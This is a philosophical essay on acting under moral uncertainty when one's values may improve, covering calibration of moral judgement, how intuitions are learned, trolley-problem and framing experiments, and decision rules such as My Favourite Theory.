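# Acting under moral uncertainty when one's own values may improve

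## The problem and its basic terms

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters or what is right, rather than about the facts. A person can know every relevant fact and still not know what she ought to do, and she usually has to act anyway. The problem is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenist theologians of the seventeenth century held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question in the late twentieth century, and sustained work on it dates from Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000).

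Much of the modern work takes a person's current moral beliefs as its starting point. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), for example, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord largely set aside how confident one should be in particular moral theories and ask how to act when one is unsure. But a person's values may deserve more trust in some matters than in others, and they may also improve. Someone who accepts both points also has to decide whether to leave some choices until later, if she has reason to expect that she will be wiser then.

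### Three choices

An agent has three decisions to make. The first is whether to keep a promise to help a friend move house on Saturday, now that something more pleasant has come up. She is confident that she should keep it. She has made and kept many promises, she has seen what happens when people break them, and almost everyone she knows would agree. MacAskill and colleagues think that high confidence is reasonable where agreement is this wide. Their example is the wrongness of killing an innocent adult, other things being equal, and an everyday promise looks like a less serious case of the same kind.

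She also helps to run a small charitable fund, which can pay either for better conditions for laying hens or for a health programme that saves human lives. To choose well, she needs some idea of how much hen suffering it takes to outweigh one human life. She thinks that pain is bad whoever feels it and that a human life matters much more than a hen's, but no particular amount seems right to her. She doubts her own opinions on the question, and people who have thought about it for just as long disagree with her and with each other.

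The last decision is about which lives to make possible. Suppose her choice will help determine what sorts of beings come to exist, and that they will differ from any now existing in what they want, how long they last, and perhaps whether they can be counted as separate individuals. Moral theories conflict even when the new lives are human. Sotala's *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* starts from a stock example in which a new technology would let more humans live on another planet, with slightly less well-being than people have on Earth. Suppose ten billion people live at a well-being level of 10, and the technology would add ten billion more at a level of 8. Total well-being would rise from 100 billion to 180 billion, but average well-being would fall from 10 to 9, so a total utilitarian would welcome the change and an average utilitarian would regret it. Many people also believe that it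 is wrong to create a bad life but that nobody has a duty to create a good one, which leaves it unclear what to do about a life that might turn out either way. With beings of a new kind, the agent also has no firm idea of what a good life for them would be. In this decision she cannot say which considerations count, let alone how much.

### Value function, credence, choiceworthiness

An agent's value function is whatever ranks outcomes or acts as better or worse from her point of view, whether or not she can state it. It may differ from the moral theory she professes. For example, in *Value uncertainty*, Aird (2020) describes himself as roughly a classical utilitarian, someone who thinks only the well-being of conscious beings ultimately matters, but adds that he in fact values other things.

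Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent might have a credence of 0.97 that she ought to keep her promise and 0.6 that a hen's suffering matters substantially. These figures are only illustrations. She may have no credence about the new beings that she could defend even roughly.

Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral view. Some views may only rank options. On others, the size of the gap between options also matters, so one option can be slightly better than a second and vastly better than a third. This difference is important in the hen decision, where a small loss on one moral view may have to be weighed against an enormous loss on another. Decision rules specify how to combine credences with choiceworthiness, and philosophers disagree about which rule to use.

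The hen example also shows how moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty. The agent may not know how much pain a hen feels in a crowded cage, or how many hens a grant would help. Those are factual doubts, and a veterinary scientist or an accountant could reduce them. Even with all of that information, she can still be unsure how much the pain matters when human lives are at stake, and this remaining doubt is moral. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, makes much the same distinction in *Sarah McGrath: Are there moral experts?*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert. She says that two people can share all the facts about factory farming, and one may still find it an open question whether using animals for food is wrong.

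### Calibration without an answer key

So far, the agent's confidence has described how sure she feels. Whether that confidence is justified depends on her calibration, which is how closely her confidence matches her accuracy. If she is well calibrated, the judgements she holds with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Being well calibrated is different from being right often. Someone who claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is better calibrated than someone who claims 99% and is right 90% of the time, although the second person knows more.

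Most people prove overconfident when psychologists can test how often they are right. MacAskill and colleagues summarise experiments in which people who claimed to be 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time, and people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong 13% of the time. They report that most experts are as overconfident as everyone else, and infer that people are probably overconfident in ethics too. That seems a fair guess, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from matters like the spelling of difficult words. It doesn't show how much of the overconfidence carries over to ethics, or whether it affects judgements about promises as much as judgements about hens.

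Testing the reliability of moral judgements directly would require scoring them against the right answers, and people don't agree on what those are. McGrath compares the case with weather forecasting, where anyone can check a forecast by going outside. Similarly, a customer can tell a good cobbler from a bad one by wearing the shoes, without knowing anything about shoemaking. She then considers Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, who reach different conclusions from different theories. To decide which of them is more reliable, one has to use one's own moral judgement, which is part of what needed checking. MacAskill and colleagues point out a further obstacle: fundamental moral truths are necessarily true. A forecaster builds up a record because rain falls on some days and not on others, but the truth of a basic moral principle doesn't change from day to day.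 One could still count successes across many different principles, but that would require already knowing which principles are true.

In 1998, Robert Cummins made a broader version of this complaint, against philosophers' intuitive judgements about all kinds of described cases. He used "calibration" in a slightly different sense, to mean certifying that an instrument is reliable, but that also requires a key. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* sets out the argument. When Galileo saw mountains on the moon, his critics could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them, and the proper reply was to point it at objects of known size and distance. Cummins thought that the known values for intuitions could come only from a finished theory of the subject, and that anyone who had such a theory would no longer need the intuitions.

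Irikefe objects that this standard is too strict, because eyesight would fail it too. An eye specialist relies on her own vision to test a patient's, and at some point in the chain there is a pair of eyes that nobody has tested, yet people test eyesight every day. In *Intuition & Calibration*, Weinberg, Crowley, Gonnerman and colleagues (2012) considered the more modest method of checking an instrument on part of its range, adding an account of how it works, and extrapolating to the rest. They concluded that there was not yet a good way to do this for philosophical intuitions, though one might be found. Irikefe is more hopeful. He would start from ordinary judgements, such as that an act is kind or cruel, and extend the trust they have earned to judgements about unusual cases, provided that those cases could easily happen in the world as it is.

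If he is right, that supports the agent's judgement about her promise but helps very little with the beings of a new kind. Galileo's telescope had the same limitation. Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, observes that it was tested on things on earth, such as towers, and never on lunar craters, and that opponents exploited this gap. The lunar mountains turned out to be real, but tests on towers could not by themselves have established that.

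There are partial substitutes for an answer key in ethics. MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating a change of mind as evidence that the person was wrong before. Someone who claims 99% confidence in utilitarianism and becomes an egalitarian a year later was probably overconfident. McGrath similarly suggests that if I have repeatedly come round to your view after we disagreed, I have some reason to think you are right where we disagree now. She adds that unrest in a society is some evidence of injustice, so ethics is not wholly cut off from feedback. Counting changes of mind assumes that the later opinion is better, but people also change their minds because they are tired or have spent time with different people, which is a poor reason to count their earlier opinions as wrong.

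### Not knowing what one values

Moral judgements can be accurate only if there is something for them to be accurate about, and philosophers disagree about what that is and whether it exists. Aird avoids this dispute by using the term "value uncertainty" for uncertainty about what a person values or prefers. Even someone who denies that there are objective moral facts can have this kind of uncertainty. He distinguishes four overlapping types of value uncertainty.

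Present value uncertainty is not knowing what one values now. It arises because different sets of values can explain the same behaviour. A student who leaves her work to the last minute may like stress, or may give too little weight to next week. People can be unsure of their own values in the same way. If our agent buys cheap eggs and also gives to an animal charity, her conduct fits either a weak concern for hens or a strong concern combined with ignorance of how farmers produce the eggs. Watching what she does in different circumstances would help distinguish these explanations.

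Informational value uncertainty is uncertainty about what one would value with better knowledge or beliefs. Aird imagines a woman who doesn't care about octopuses but would if she learned about their nervous systems and behaviour. New experiences or better concepts can have the same effect. For example, someone who cares about his future self would have to rethink that concern if he became convinced that nobody stays the same person over time. The decision about new beings could require a similar revision, since "a life" may not be the right unit for them.

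Of the other two types, predictive uncertainty is about the values a person will hold later, whatever the cause, including misinformation, the example of high-status people, old age or hormonal changes. Idealised uncertainty is about the values an improved version of the person would hold, for instance after long reflection. Aird grants that it is hard to specify what the improvement would be.

All four types involve a value to be uncertain about, whether the agent holds it now, will hold it later, or would hold it if she were better placed. But there may not always be such a value. Aird doubts that anyone has a neat and lasting set of values, yet his list has no type for having no settled value at all. The closest item is what he calls value conflict, which he does not count as uncertainty. In his example, a woman values both maximising welfare and absolutely respecting people's rights.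 It would be a mistake for her to try to discover which she really holds, because she holds both.

Sotala comes closer with what he calls intrinsic moral uncertainty, in which a person does not know which basic principles to endorse and no fact about the world would settle the question. He likens it to a power struggle between parts of the mind. One reader of the post objected that such a mind has merely not finished computing, since models of how brains reach decisions predict that some option eventually wins. Sotala replied that a person can act and still be torn over whether the action was right. This is a good reply, but it does not show that any such conflict is permanent, and he admitted that his evidence was mostly introspection. Another reader proposed a separate category for people who don't have an answer, which seems to be the agent's condition when she thinks about a new kind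 of being.

What she should do about her ignorance depends on what kind it is. If she has a value but cannot identify it, she can study her own behavior. If knowing more would change her value, she can learn more. If she has no value, neither method will reveal one, and she will have to form one.

### Four responses

The simplest response is to act on one's present values. That seems plainly sufficient for the promise, but it can look reckless in other cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and can do something that would benefit one human very slightly while harming those animals on a massive scale. The most probable view permits the act, but the chance that it is deeply wrong is almost even. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, would answer that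 doubts about basic moral principles make no difference to what a person ought to do.

Alternatively, she can hedge by choosing an option that does tolerably well on several of the moral views she takes seriously. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, illustrates this in its guide *Moral uncertainty* with a diner who thinks it 55% likely that animal welfare has no moral significance and 45% likely that it has, in which case ordering the foie gras would be deeply wrong. The diner would enjoy the vegetarian risotto just as much, so avoiding the foie gras involves no sacrifice. The charitable fund does face a trade-off, because money spent on the hens can't be used to save human lives. To hedge there, she must compare how much is at stake on one view with how much is at stake on another.

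She can also inquire by reading, reflecting, talking to people who disagree with her or seeking out new experiences. This takes time and effort. Aird notes that exposing a person to new facts and experiences can change her values as well as help predict how they would change, and he advises doing it cautiously, if at all.

Or she can wait, and keep the choice open until she knows more.

These responses compete. Inquiry usually involves some waiting, but the friend is moving on Saturday, and a hen in a cage this year gains nothing from what the agent works out next year. If she acts at once, she may close off the options she would have judged best after inquiry, especially when the act creates beings who will then have claims of their own. Hedging requires credences, and she has hardly any in the decision where she most wants protection from her own mistakes. Waiting is worth something only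 if her later values are better than her current ones. Aird mentions the donor who wonders whether to give now in case his values drift, that is, change for reasons unrelated to evidence or argument. Whether an agent has reason to wait or to decide today therefore depends on whether she expects to learn or to drift, and she may well be unable to tell in advance which will happen.

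## Where present values are reliable and where they are not

The agent is sure about her promise, doubtful about the hens and doesn't know what to think about beings of a new kind. Her confidence proves little, since nobody can check her moral judgements against known answers. But she can ask how she formed each judgement and whether that experience fits the case, much as one might trust a mushroom picker in the woods where he grew up but hesitate to follow him in another country. Psychologists know a good deal about how animals and people come to feel that an act is good or bad, which helps predict where those feelings will mislead them.

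### How people learn moral intuitions

A moral intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning, often with a feeling of approval or disgust. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene explains such judgements using a distinction from computer science between model-free and model-based learning.

In model-free learning, an animal attaches a value directly to an act in a given situation, based on how that act has turned out before. Suppose a rat turns right out of a red room and finds cheese. The next time it is in the red room, it feels an urge to turn right because doing so has come to feel good, not because it pictures the next room or the cheese there. In a simple version, each experience moves the stored value part of the way towards the latest result. If the cheese is worth 10, the value of turning right starts at 0 and each trip closes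 half the gap, the value rises to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. Reaching the red room now works as a reward too, so if the rat got there by turning left out of a blue room, turning left in the blue room also gains value. A rat can learn a whole route this way, working backwards from the cheese.

Model-based learning builds a picture of how the world works. A rat that has explored a maze has something like a map, and can choose a route by working out where each turn leads. This takes more memory and computation, and each extra step can introduce a mistake. But if someone moves the cheese or blocks a passage, the rat can use its map to change its route at once, while a rat with only habits may have to start learning again.

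An experiment called devaluation separates the two processes. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat its fill away from the lever before putting it back. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing, because it has learned to value the pressing itself. Long training makes this worse. When experimenters add something nauseating to a food, rats with a long habit of eating it may need more bouts of sickness before they stop than rats with less practice.

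In 2013 the psychologists Molly Crockett and Fiery Cushman independently proposed that human moral judgement draws on the same two processes, model-free and model-based learning, and Greene agrees. When the agent imagines leaving her friend to carry the boxes alone, she feels uncomfortable before she has worked out what would follow. She can also reason that he has hired the van for one day and will be slower to help her next time. Intuition and model-free learning don't match perfectly, because some intuitions, like those about grammar, may come from models that people use unconsciously. Greene expects these intuitions to be inflexible too, because people can't inspect and adjust a model they aren't aware of.

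### Good data and a good trainer

Learned feelings can be very good guides. Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, cited research suggesting that the emotions work as a flexible learning system, and argued against treating moral intuitions as crude reflexes. His main example, as Greene retells it, is a defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she senses that the jury isn't with her and increasingly feels she should drop her usual detached style. She speaks from the heart and wins. At first she could hardly have explained the feeling, but years of trial and error had taught her to read people.

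Railton also defends a reaction that psychologists often cite to show how stubborn intuition can be. People condemn an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once, using several kinds of birth control, and keep condemning them even when they can't say why. No harm results in the story, but Railton replies that the pair took a foolish risk with their relationship, so people may be responding to a real danger that they can't put into words.

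Greene accepts most of this, but sets two conditions for a good intuition. First, the learner needs good data, meaning cases that represent the ones she will have to judge later. Someone who learns to fish in the Caribbean may manage in the Mediterranean, but not when ice fishing in Manitoba. Second, she needs a good trainer, meaning feedback that fits her values. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it can't detect. The rat learns to like the food with every meal, so more experience only strengthens the mistake.

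Ordinary promises meet both conditions fairly well. People start learning about them as small children, and those they let down tell them so. Greene is similarly optimistic about other rules for getting along within a group, such as those against stealing and lying. He is much more pessimistic about disputes between groups, where a person often learns only which opinions her own side rewards. He changes the lawyer's story to make the point. A prosecutor with an even finer feel for the jury could play on its racial fears and convict an innocent man, so the skill that helped the lawyer win didn't also make her right.

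Greene adds that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time. This is true of any two judgements that contradict each other, but it doesn't mean that half of the people are wrong. If nine people in ten oppose a practice, perhaps only the tenth is mistaken. The case for distrusting intuitions therefore depends more on the evidence of bad training than on the disagreement.

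Railton had already conceded that if a person's experience is impoverished, unrepresentative or biased, her responses will be too. He and Greene differ mainly in emphasis, which Greene traces to his view that moral philosophy should help settle disagreements, where intuitions are least reliable. A philosopher who mainly wants to explain why everyday wrongs are wrong has less reason to dwell on the failures of intuition. A later reply to Railton, *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, argues that even if intuitions come from a rational learning process, philosophers who appeal to them must still give reasons to trust them.

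The agent's feelings about hens do badly on both conditions. She has met few hens and knows them mostly through eating eggs. Each cheap omelette was pleasant, and any suffering behind it happened out of sight, so she could not learn from it. She is like the rat with the poisoned food, except that the harm falls on someone else. Eckl (2025), in *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*, argues that if moral thinking requires feelings, people should re-examine their feelings about animals more rigorously than they do now.

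The second condition is hard to apply for anyone who doubts her own values, because Greene asks whether the feedback fits the values we hold. For a rat that wants to live, poisoned food is bad by that standard, but the agent is unsure what her standard for hens should be. She can see that her training was one-sided without knowing what better training would have taught her.

### The footbridge and the switch

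Greene's best-known examples are two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Either act kills one person and saves five, yet people in many cultures judge the push to be worse, and very few can give a coherent reason.

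Greene argues that people have learned to recoil from violence. Pushing the man is a deliberate, active harm that uses one's own strength, and acts like that nearly always end badly because the victim suffers and other people punish the attacker. People haven't learned to associate flipping a switch with such results. The footbridge case stipulates that this particular act of violence has the best possible result, but the horror people feel can't adjust to that stipulation, just as the rat's urge to press the lever can't adjust to its full stomach. Greene imagines a philosophical rat that keeps pressing and explains that it does so out of duty.

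Greene objects to a common way of testing moral theories. Critics of utilitarianism describe a world in which slavery produces the most happiness, and invite readers to reject any theory that would allow it. Greene thinks such a world is much further from ours than it sounds. To see this, he suggests asking whether you would agree to be a slave for half your life to own a slave for the other half.

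Greene's explanation may be right, but it supports utilitarianism less than it first appears to. If the use of one's own strength is morally irrelevant and nothing else separates the two cases, people are making a mistake in at least one of them. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, follows Kumar and Campbell in pointing out that we can't tell which one. The push may upset people too much, or the switch may upset them too little because the killing feels remote. Greene has acknowledged this. There may also be a relevant difference between the cases, since pushing uses the man's death as a means of saving the others, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. The doctrine of double effect treats the first kind of killing as worse.

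People who would push the man are not necessarily better reasoners either. Irikefe describes a 2015 study in which Kahane and colleagues gave participants four dilemmas of this type and asked them about everyday misconduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year. Participants who were more willing to sacrifice one person for several were also more lenient about the misconduct (r = 0.25). More lenient participants tended to have stronger psychopathic traits (r = 0.58) and less concern for others (r = 0.29). The correlation of 0.25 is modest, as each measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Still, the results suggest that some people approve of pushing because harm bothers them less, rather than because they have thought harder about the consequences.

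Greene advises people to reason from goals and consequences when they face problems their intuitions are poorly suited to. He grants that this also relies on bare judgements of value, such as that it is better for more people to be happy than fewer, but he thinks these are safer because they aren't about particular acts. Greene's advice is good for someone with a clear goal and an outdated habit, but it is less useful to the agent when she thinks about new beings, because she doesn't know what her goal should be.

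### What the experiments found

Experimenters test moral judgement by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions, and seeing whether people's answers change. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tried this on professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Participants judged trolley cases, cases that contrast harming someone with failing to help, and cases of moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. Order affected the philosophers about as much as the other groups. People who saw the footbridge case (pushing someone in front of the trolley) before the switch case (diverting the trolley) were more likely to judge the two alike, mainly because order affected their judgement of the switch case. Order also affected which general principles the philosophers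 then endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect.

A second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), gave philosophers a better chance of avoiding bias. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two trolley cases, in random order, on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. They then made choices modelled on an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Programme A would save 200. Programme B has a one-quarter chance of saving all 800 and a three-quarters chance of saving nobody, so on average it also saves 200. Some participants instead read how many people would die under each programme. People generally prefer the safe programme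 when the description mentions lives saved, and the gamble when it mentions deaths.

The experimenters told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. Order and wording still substantially affected the philosophers' answers, no less than in the other group. The effects were also no smaller among participants who already knew the trolley problem or the research on wording, who said that their opinions had been stable, or who claimed expertise on these very issues. Fifteen seconds is not much time to reflect, and a philosopher who spent a year on the problem might do better, but many of those with settled opinions had presumably already thought about it at length.

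According to Tobia and colleagues, defenders of philosophical expertise have to show that philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann looked for such an advantage in an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each testing a different bias. Across the five scenarios combined, changes in presentation shifted both groups' judgments. The shift was somewhat larger among laypeople, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

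When Horvath and Wiegmann tested each scenario separately by a strict standard, only the choice modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's gamble affected the philosophers. Laypeople were also affected by whether a question about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman mentioned the five lives saved or the one life lost. Horvath and Wiegmann count this as a real advantage for the philosophers, but the evidence is weak. An effect of about the same size in both groups can be significant in only one. Horvath and Wiegmann also conceded in discussion that the shark result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once, though the gamble result would (p = 0.006). Tobia and colleagues had earlier reported that philosophers' judgements of a case, like other people's, depend on whether they imagine themselves or someone else acting in it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no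 clear sign of this in either group, and they cite another failed replication.

The wider research is uneven. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* surveys such experiments and uses funnel plots to check for publication bias. A funnel plot graphs each study's effect size against its number of participants. Small studies should scatter evenly around the result of the large ones, so if most of them fall on one side, researchers have probably left their less exciting results unpublished. The plot for order effects was somewhat lopsided, but the reviewer still thought the effects were probably real. They seem to occur mostly in difficult cases, and it seems that an earlier case can make people stricter about a later one but not more lenient.

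The evidence that disgust influences moral judgments is much weaker. In one experiment, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at a particular word. About a third of them then disapproved of a student representative whose only act was to choose discussion topics that would appeal to both students and professors. But several direct replications of experiments on disgust and cleanliness have failed, and the funnel plot of the studies was badly misshapen. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* concluded that the evidence didn't support a real effect.

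These results give the agent little reason to doubt her promise, because judgments about clear cases hardly change. The same reviewer remarks that no preceding story would make him endorse murder for fun. The agent has more reason to be wary of her reaction when she reads that a grant would spare ten thousand hens a life in cages. She might have felt quite differently if the application had described the people who would die without that money.

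### What counts as unfamiliar

In an earlier article, Greene called a problem unfamiliar if our evolutionary, cultural and personal experience of it is inadequate, and advised relying less on intuition for such problems. Dale objects that nobody can apply this definition. One of Greene's examples is driving a car for the first time. But a new driver can already judge distances, follow moving objects and read signs, and she has probably spent years in the passenger seat. If driving is still unfamiliar to her, then a little novelty must be enough to make a problem unfamiliar, and almost every decision would qualify, since no two are exactly alike.

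Dale looks for a better way to separate familiar problems from unfamiliar ones. Brain scans won't help, because some regions that Greene assigns to conscious reasoning also appear on his list for emotion. A list of new problems won't work either, because people's experience differs. The daughter of climate scientists may have thought about climate change since childhood, while her friend has barely considered it. Greene could let people judge for themselves how familiar a problem is, but people are poor observers of their own minds. Dale's most promising suggestion is that a problem can be unfamiliar as a whole even when its parts are familiar, just as a new model of car can be made from well-known materials. He gives this up too, because he can't say how much new thinking the whole must require to count as unfamiliar.

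The footbridge is a case of this kind. Hardly anyone has been in that situation, but most people know something about betrayal, being used for someone else's purposes, and having no good option. According to the lecture notes *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, anyone who wants to call the case familiar must identify its key parts, show that each is familiar, and show that combining them adds nothing new.

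A change to the agent's promise shows how hard that last step can be. Suppose that before Saturday her friend divides into two people, both with all his memories and equally like him. One tells her not to bother coming, but the other is counting on her. She has dealt with promises, house moves, and friends who did or didn't let her off. She has even made promises to couples, but then there were two people from the start. Here she made one promise to one person, who could have released her from it, and now two people have an equal claim to be him. She can't tell from her experience of keeping promises whether one of them can release her.

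This suggests that the agent can ask what made her intuition a good guide in the past and whether that still holds, which is more precise than asking whether a case is familiar. Greene makes a narrower version of this point in his 2017 paper, where he says that intuitions do poorly when acts have different results from those they had where people acquired the intuitions. In the footbridge case, violence no longer has its usual connection to bad results. In the case of the divided friend, there is no longer one person to whom she owes the promise. If she makes an ordinary promise to a new colleague in a strange city, much is new to her, but nothing that matters to the promise has changed.

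This doesn't fully answer Dale, since she may not know what her intuitions depend on. According to the same lecture notes, fast judgement has blind spots in other fields, even among experts, so a case that looks ordinary may still cause trouble. But she can examine one judgement at a time and decide how much to trust it, without a threshold that sorts whole problems into two groups.

All of this assumes that moral intuitions have something to be wrong about. *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* raises the alternative that ethics resembles grammar. On the usual view, no linguist could discover that native speakers' quick judgements about their own language are systematically mistaken. If ethics were like that, it would be hard to make sense of the idea of an unfamiliar moral problem.

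### Extending a theory beyond ordinary cases

When one has no clear feeling about a new case, applying the principle that best explains one's firm judgements may not settle it, because several principles may explain those judgements equally well.

Curve fitting is a useful comparison. Suppose that three firm judgements are points on a graph at x = 1, 2 and 3, and that y equals x at each of them. The line y = x passes through all three. So does the curve

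y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

whatever the value of c, because the added term is zero at each point. Let c be 0.1. At x = 2.5, between two of the known points, the line gives 2.5 and the curve about 2.46. At x = 10, the line gives 10 and the curve gives 60.4. If c is −0.1 instead, the curve gives −40.4. The three points do not even settle whether the value at 10 is positive or negative.

The total and average views of population rank options in the same order whenever the choice doesn't affect how many people there are, because average well-being is total well-being divided by the number of people. Nearly all of the agent's everyday choices are like this. She could judge any number of them correctly and still have no evidence about which view to follow when a decision would double the population.

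Theories of what makes a life go well can also agree about ordinary lives but disagree about unusual ones. In ordinary lives, pleasure, friendship, knowledge and getting what one wants often go together, so people seldom have to decide which matters most. But suppose a being feels intense pleasure forever, knows nobody and wants nothing else. On one theory, this could be the best life anyone has lived, while on others it is hardly a good life at all. People who try to produce the best possible outcome are especially likely to meet such cases, because an option can often score higher on one measure by giving up everything that measure leaves out.

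Simplicity is some help in choosing between moral principles. Moral judgements are erratic enough that a simple principle may be more credible than a complicated one that fits them all, just as most people would prefer a straight line through scattered data to a curve that passes through every point. But simplicity can't settle the disagreement between the total and average views in population ethics, because both are simple.

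For this reason it is hard to agree with Greene completely. If feelings about strange cases are not evidence, a principle has to be supported by ordinary cases, and those may support its rivals equally well. He could reply that some principles are plausible in themselves. Perhaps they are, but people came to find it plausible that more happiness is better while dealing with other people much like themselves. It may be unfair to test that principle on an imaginary slave society, but an agent facing a real decision about new beings still has to ask whether the principle holds for them.

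### Substitutes for an answer key

Some moral judgements can be partly tested. Musschenga (2010), in *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements*, describes a team of doctors who agree that a donor heart should go to the patient who needs it most. Because they agree, one could test whether intuition or careful scoring better identifies that patient. This would show how well people apply a shared standard, but not whether the standard is right. Musschenga thinks no such test is possible for questions like the genetic modification of animals to produce medicines, because people don't agree on the standard. The agent is in the same position with her fund and has to rely on indirect checks.

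Consistency is the easiest of these to apply. If she judges two cases differently and there is no relevant difference between them, at least one judgement is wrong. The check doesn't show which one, and how she resolves the conflict may be as arbitrary as the order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found. Her judgements can also pass the check and still be wrong.

If a person's judgement stays the same over months or years, it probably doesn't depend on their mood or on the last thing they read. But a habit can also last because nothing has ever corrected it. People may also misjudge how stable their opinions are. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later study, participants who reported stable opinions were as easily swayed as the rest.

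Agreement is strong evidence if people are more likely to be right than wrong and make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy one person's answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. The agent should therefore give little weight to her friends' agreement about hens if they all learned their attitudes in the same way. Even agreement across a whole society can be unreliable, since whole societies have accepted practices that later generations condemned.

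She can also check, as the experimenters did, whether irrelevant factors change a judgement. Suppose that 70% of people approve of an act when they read about it first and 50% when they read about it second. If approval is right, then 30% of the first group and 50% of the second are wrong. If it is wrong, the figures are 70% and 50%. In general, if order is irrelevant, a gap of 20 percentage points means that at least 10% of the answers are mistaken, averaged across the two groups. Finding no gap shows much less, because people who always gave the same wrong answer would show no gap either. The check also requires knowing which factors are irrelevant, and that can itself be a moral question. People who think it matters whether a killer uses his own hands will not accept that responding to this is a bias.

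We can use touch to check what we see. Brian Weatherson, whom Irikefe quotes, finds it hard to see how intuitions could check each other in this way. Greene's account suggests one possibility. A learned feeling and reasoning about consequences both lead us to judge it wrong to push strangers off bridges because of how they dress. Their agreement is some reassurance, though the same upbringing may have shaped both the feeling and the goal that guides the reasoning.

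The judgements these checks can establish might serve as the trusted set in what Weinberg and colleagues call extrapolative calibration, a method that extrapolates from trusted judgements to others. Irikefe reports that they doubted the method would work yet. Everyday judgements could serve as the trusted set, but no available theory of how judgement works would extend that trust to most of the cases philosophers discuss. Some theories would extend trust that far from expert, reflective or especially clear judgements, but those judgements were not a suitable trusted set.

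Irikefe answers that people use the same abilities to classify philosophers' cases as they use every day. His requirement that a case could easily happen still admits some very improbable ones, such as winning a lottery, which would take only a few balls falling differently. He also cites a link that Kahane and colleagues found between judgements about trolleys and about business ethics as evidence against a sharp break between philosophical and everyday judgement. But two judgements can be correlated without either being accurate.

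The psychology of learning could supply part of the missing theory. The agent may have good reason to trust her reaction to an injured dog, because she has lived with dogs and seen what helps them. If she responds to limping, crying and struggling, her sympathy should carry over to hens insofar as they show pain in similar ways, and someone who studies hens can tell her whether they do. This would support her belief that a hen's suffering is bad. But it would not help her judge how much of that suffering outweighs a human life, because her experience with dogs and people has given her no practice in that comparison. She would have no reliable basis even for sympathy with beings that show distress in ways she has never seen, or whose distress is unlike any she knows.

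## Choosing when confidence in one's values varies by domain

The agent has to act on the values she has, including those she has little reason to trust. When her moral views conflict, she needs a rule for combining them and a way to give less weight to her estimates where they are likely to be wrong.

### Following one theory

The simplest rule is to act on the moral theory one finds most credible. MacAskill and colleagues call this My Favourite Theory and find it in Edward Gracely's 1996 paper, one of the earliest modern works on the subject. The rule's main attraction is that it doesn't require comparing the stakes on one theory with those on another.

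Their main objection is that the answer depends on how one counts theories. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, on which she should kill, and 40% in a theory on which she must not, so under this rule she should kill. She then learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of utilitarianism and divides her 60% equally between them. On both forms she should still kill, but the theory that forbids it now has her highest credence, at 40% against 30% for each of the others. Under the rule she should now refrain, even though she is as confident as before that killing is right.

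Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two theories count as one if the agent is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. This removes the arbitrariness but leads to a worse result. Suppose Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more they matter, so she spreads the 98% evenly over 98 versions of the view, which differ only in a few rare cases. Because she might face one of those cases, the versions count as separate theories with 1% each. Utilitarianism is then her favourite theory, and under the rule she should follow it even when all 98 versions agree that doing so is wrong.

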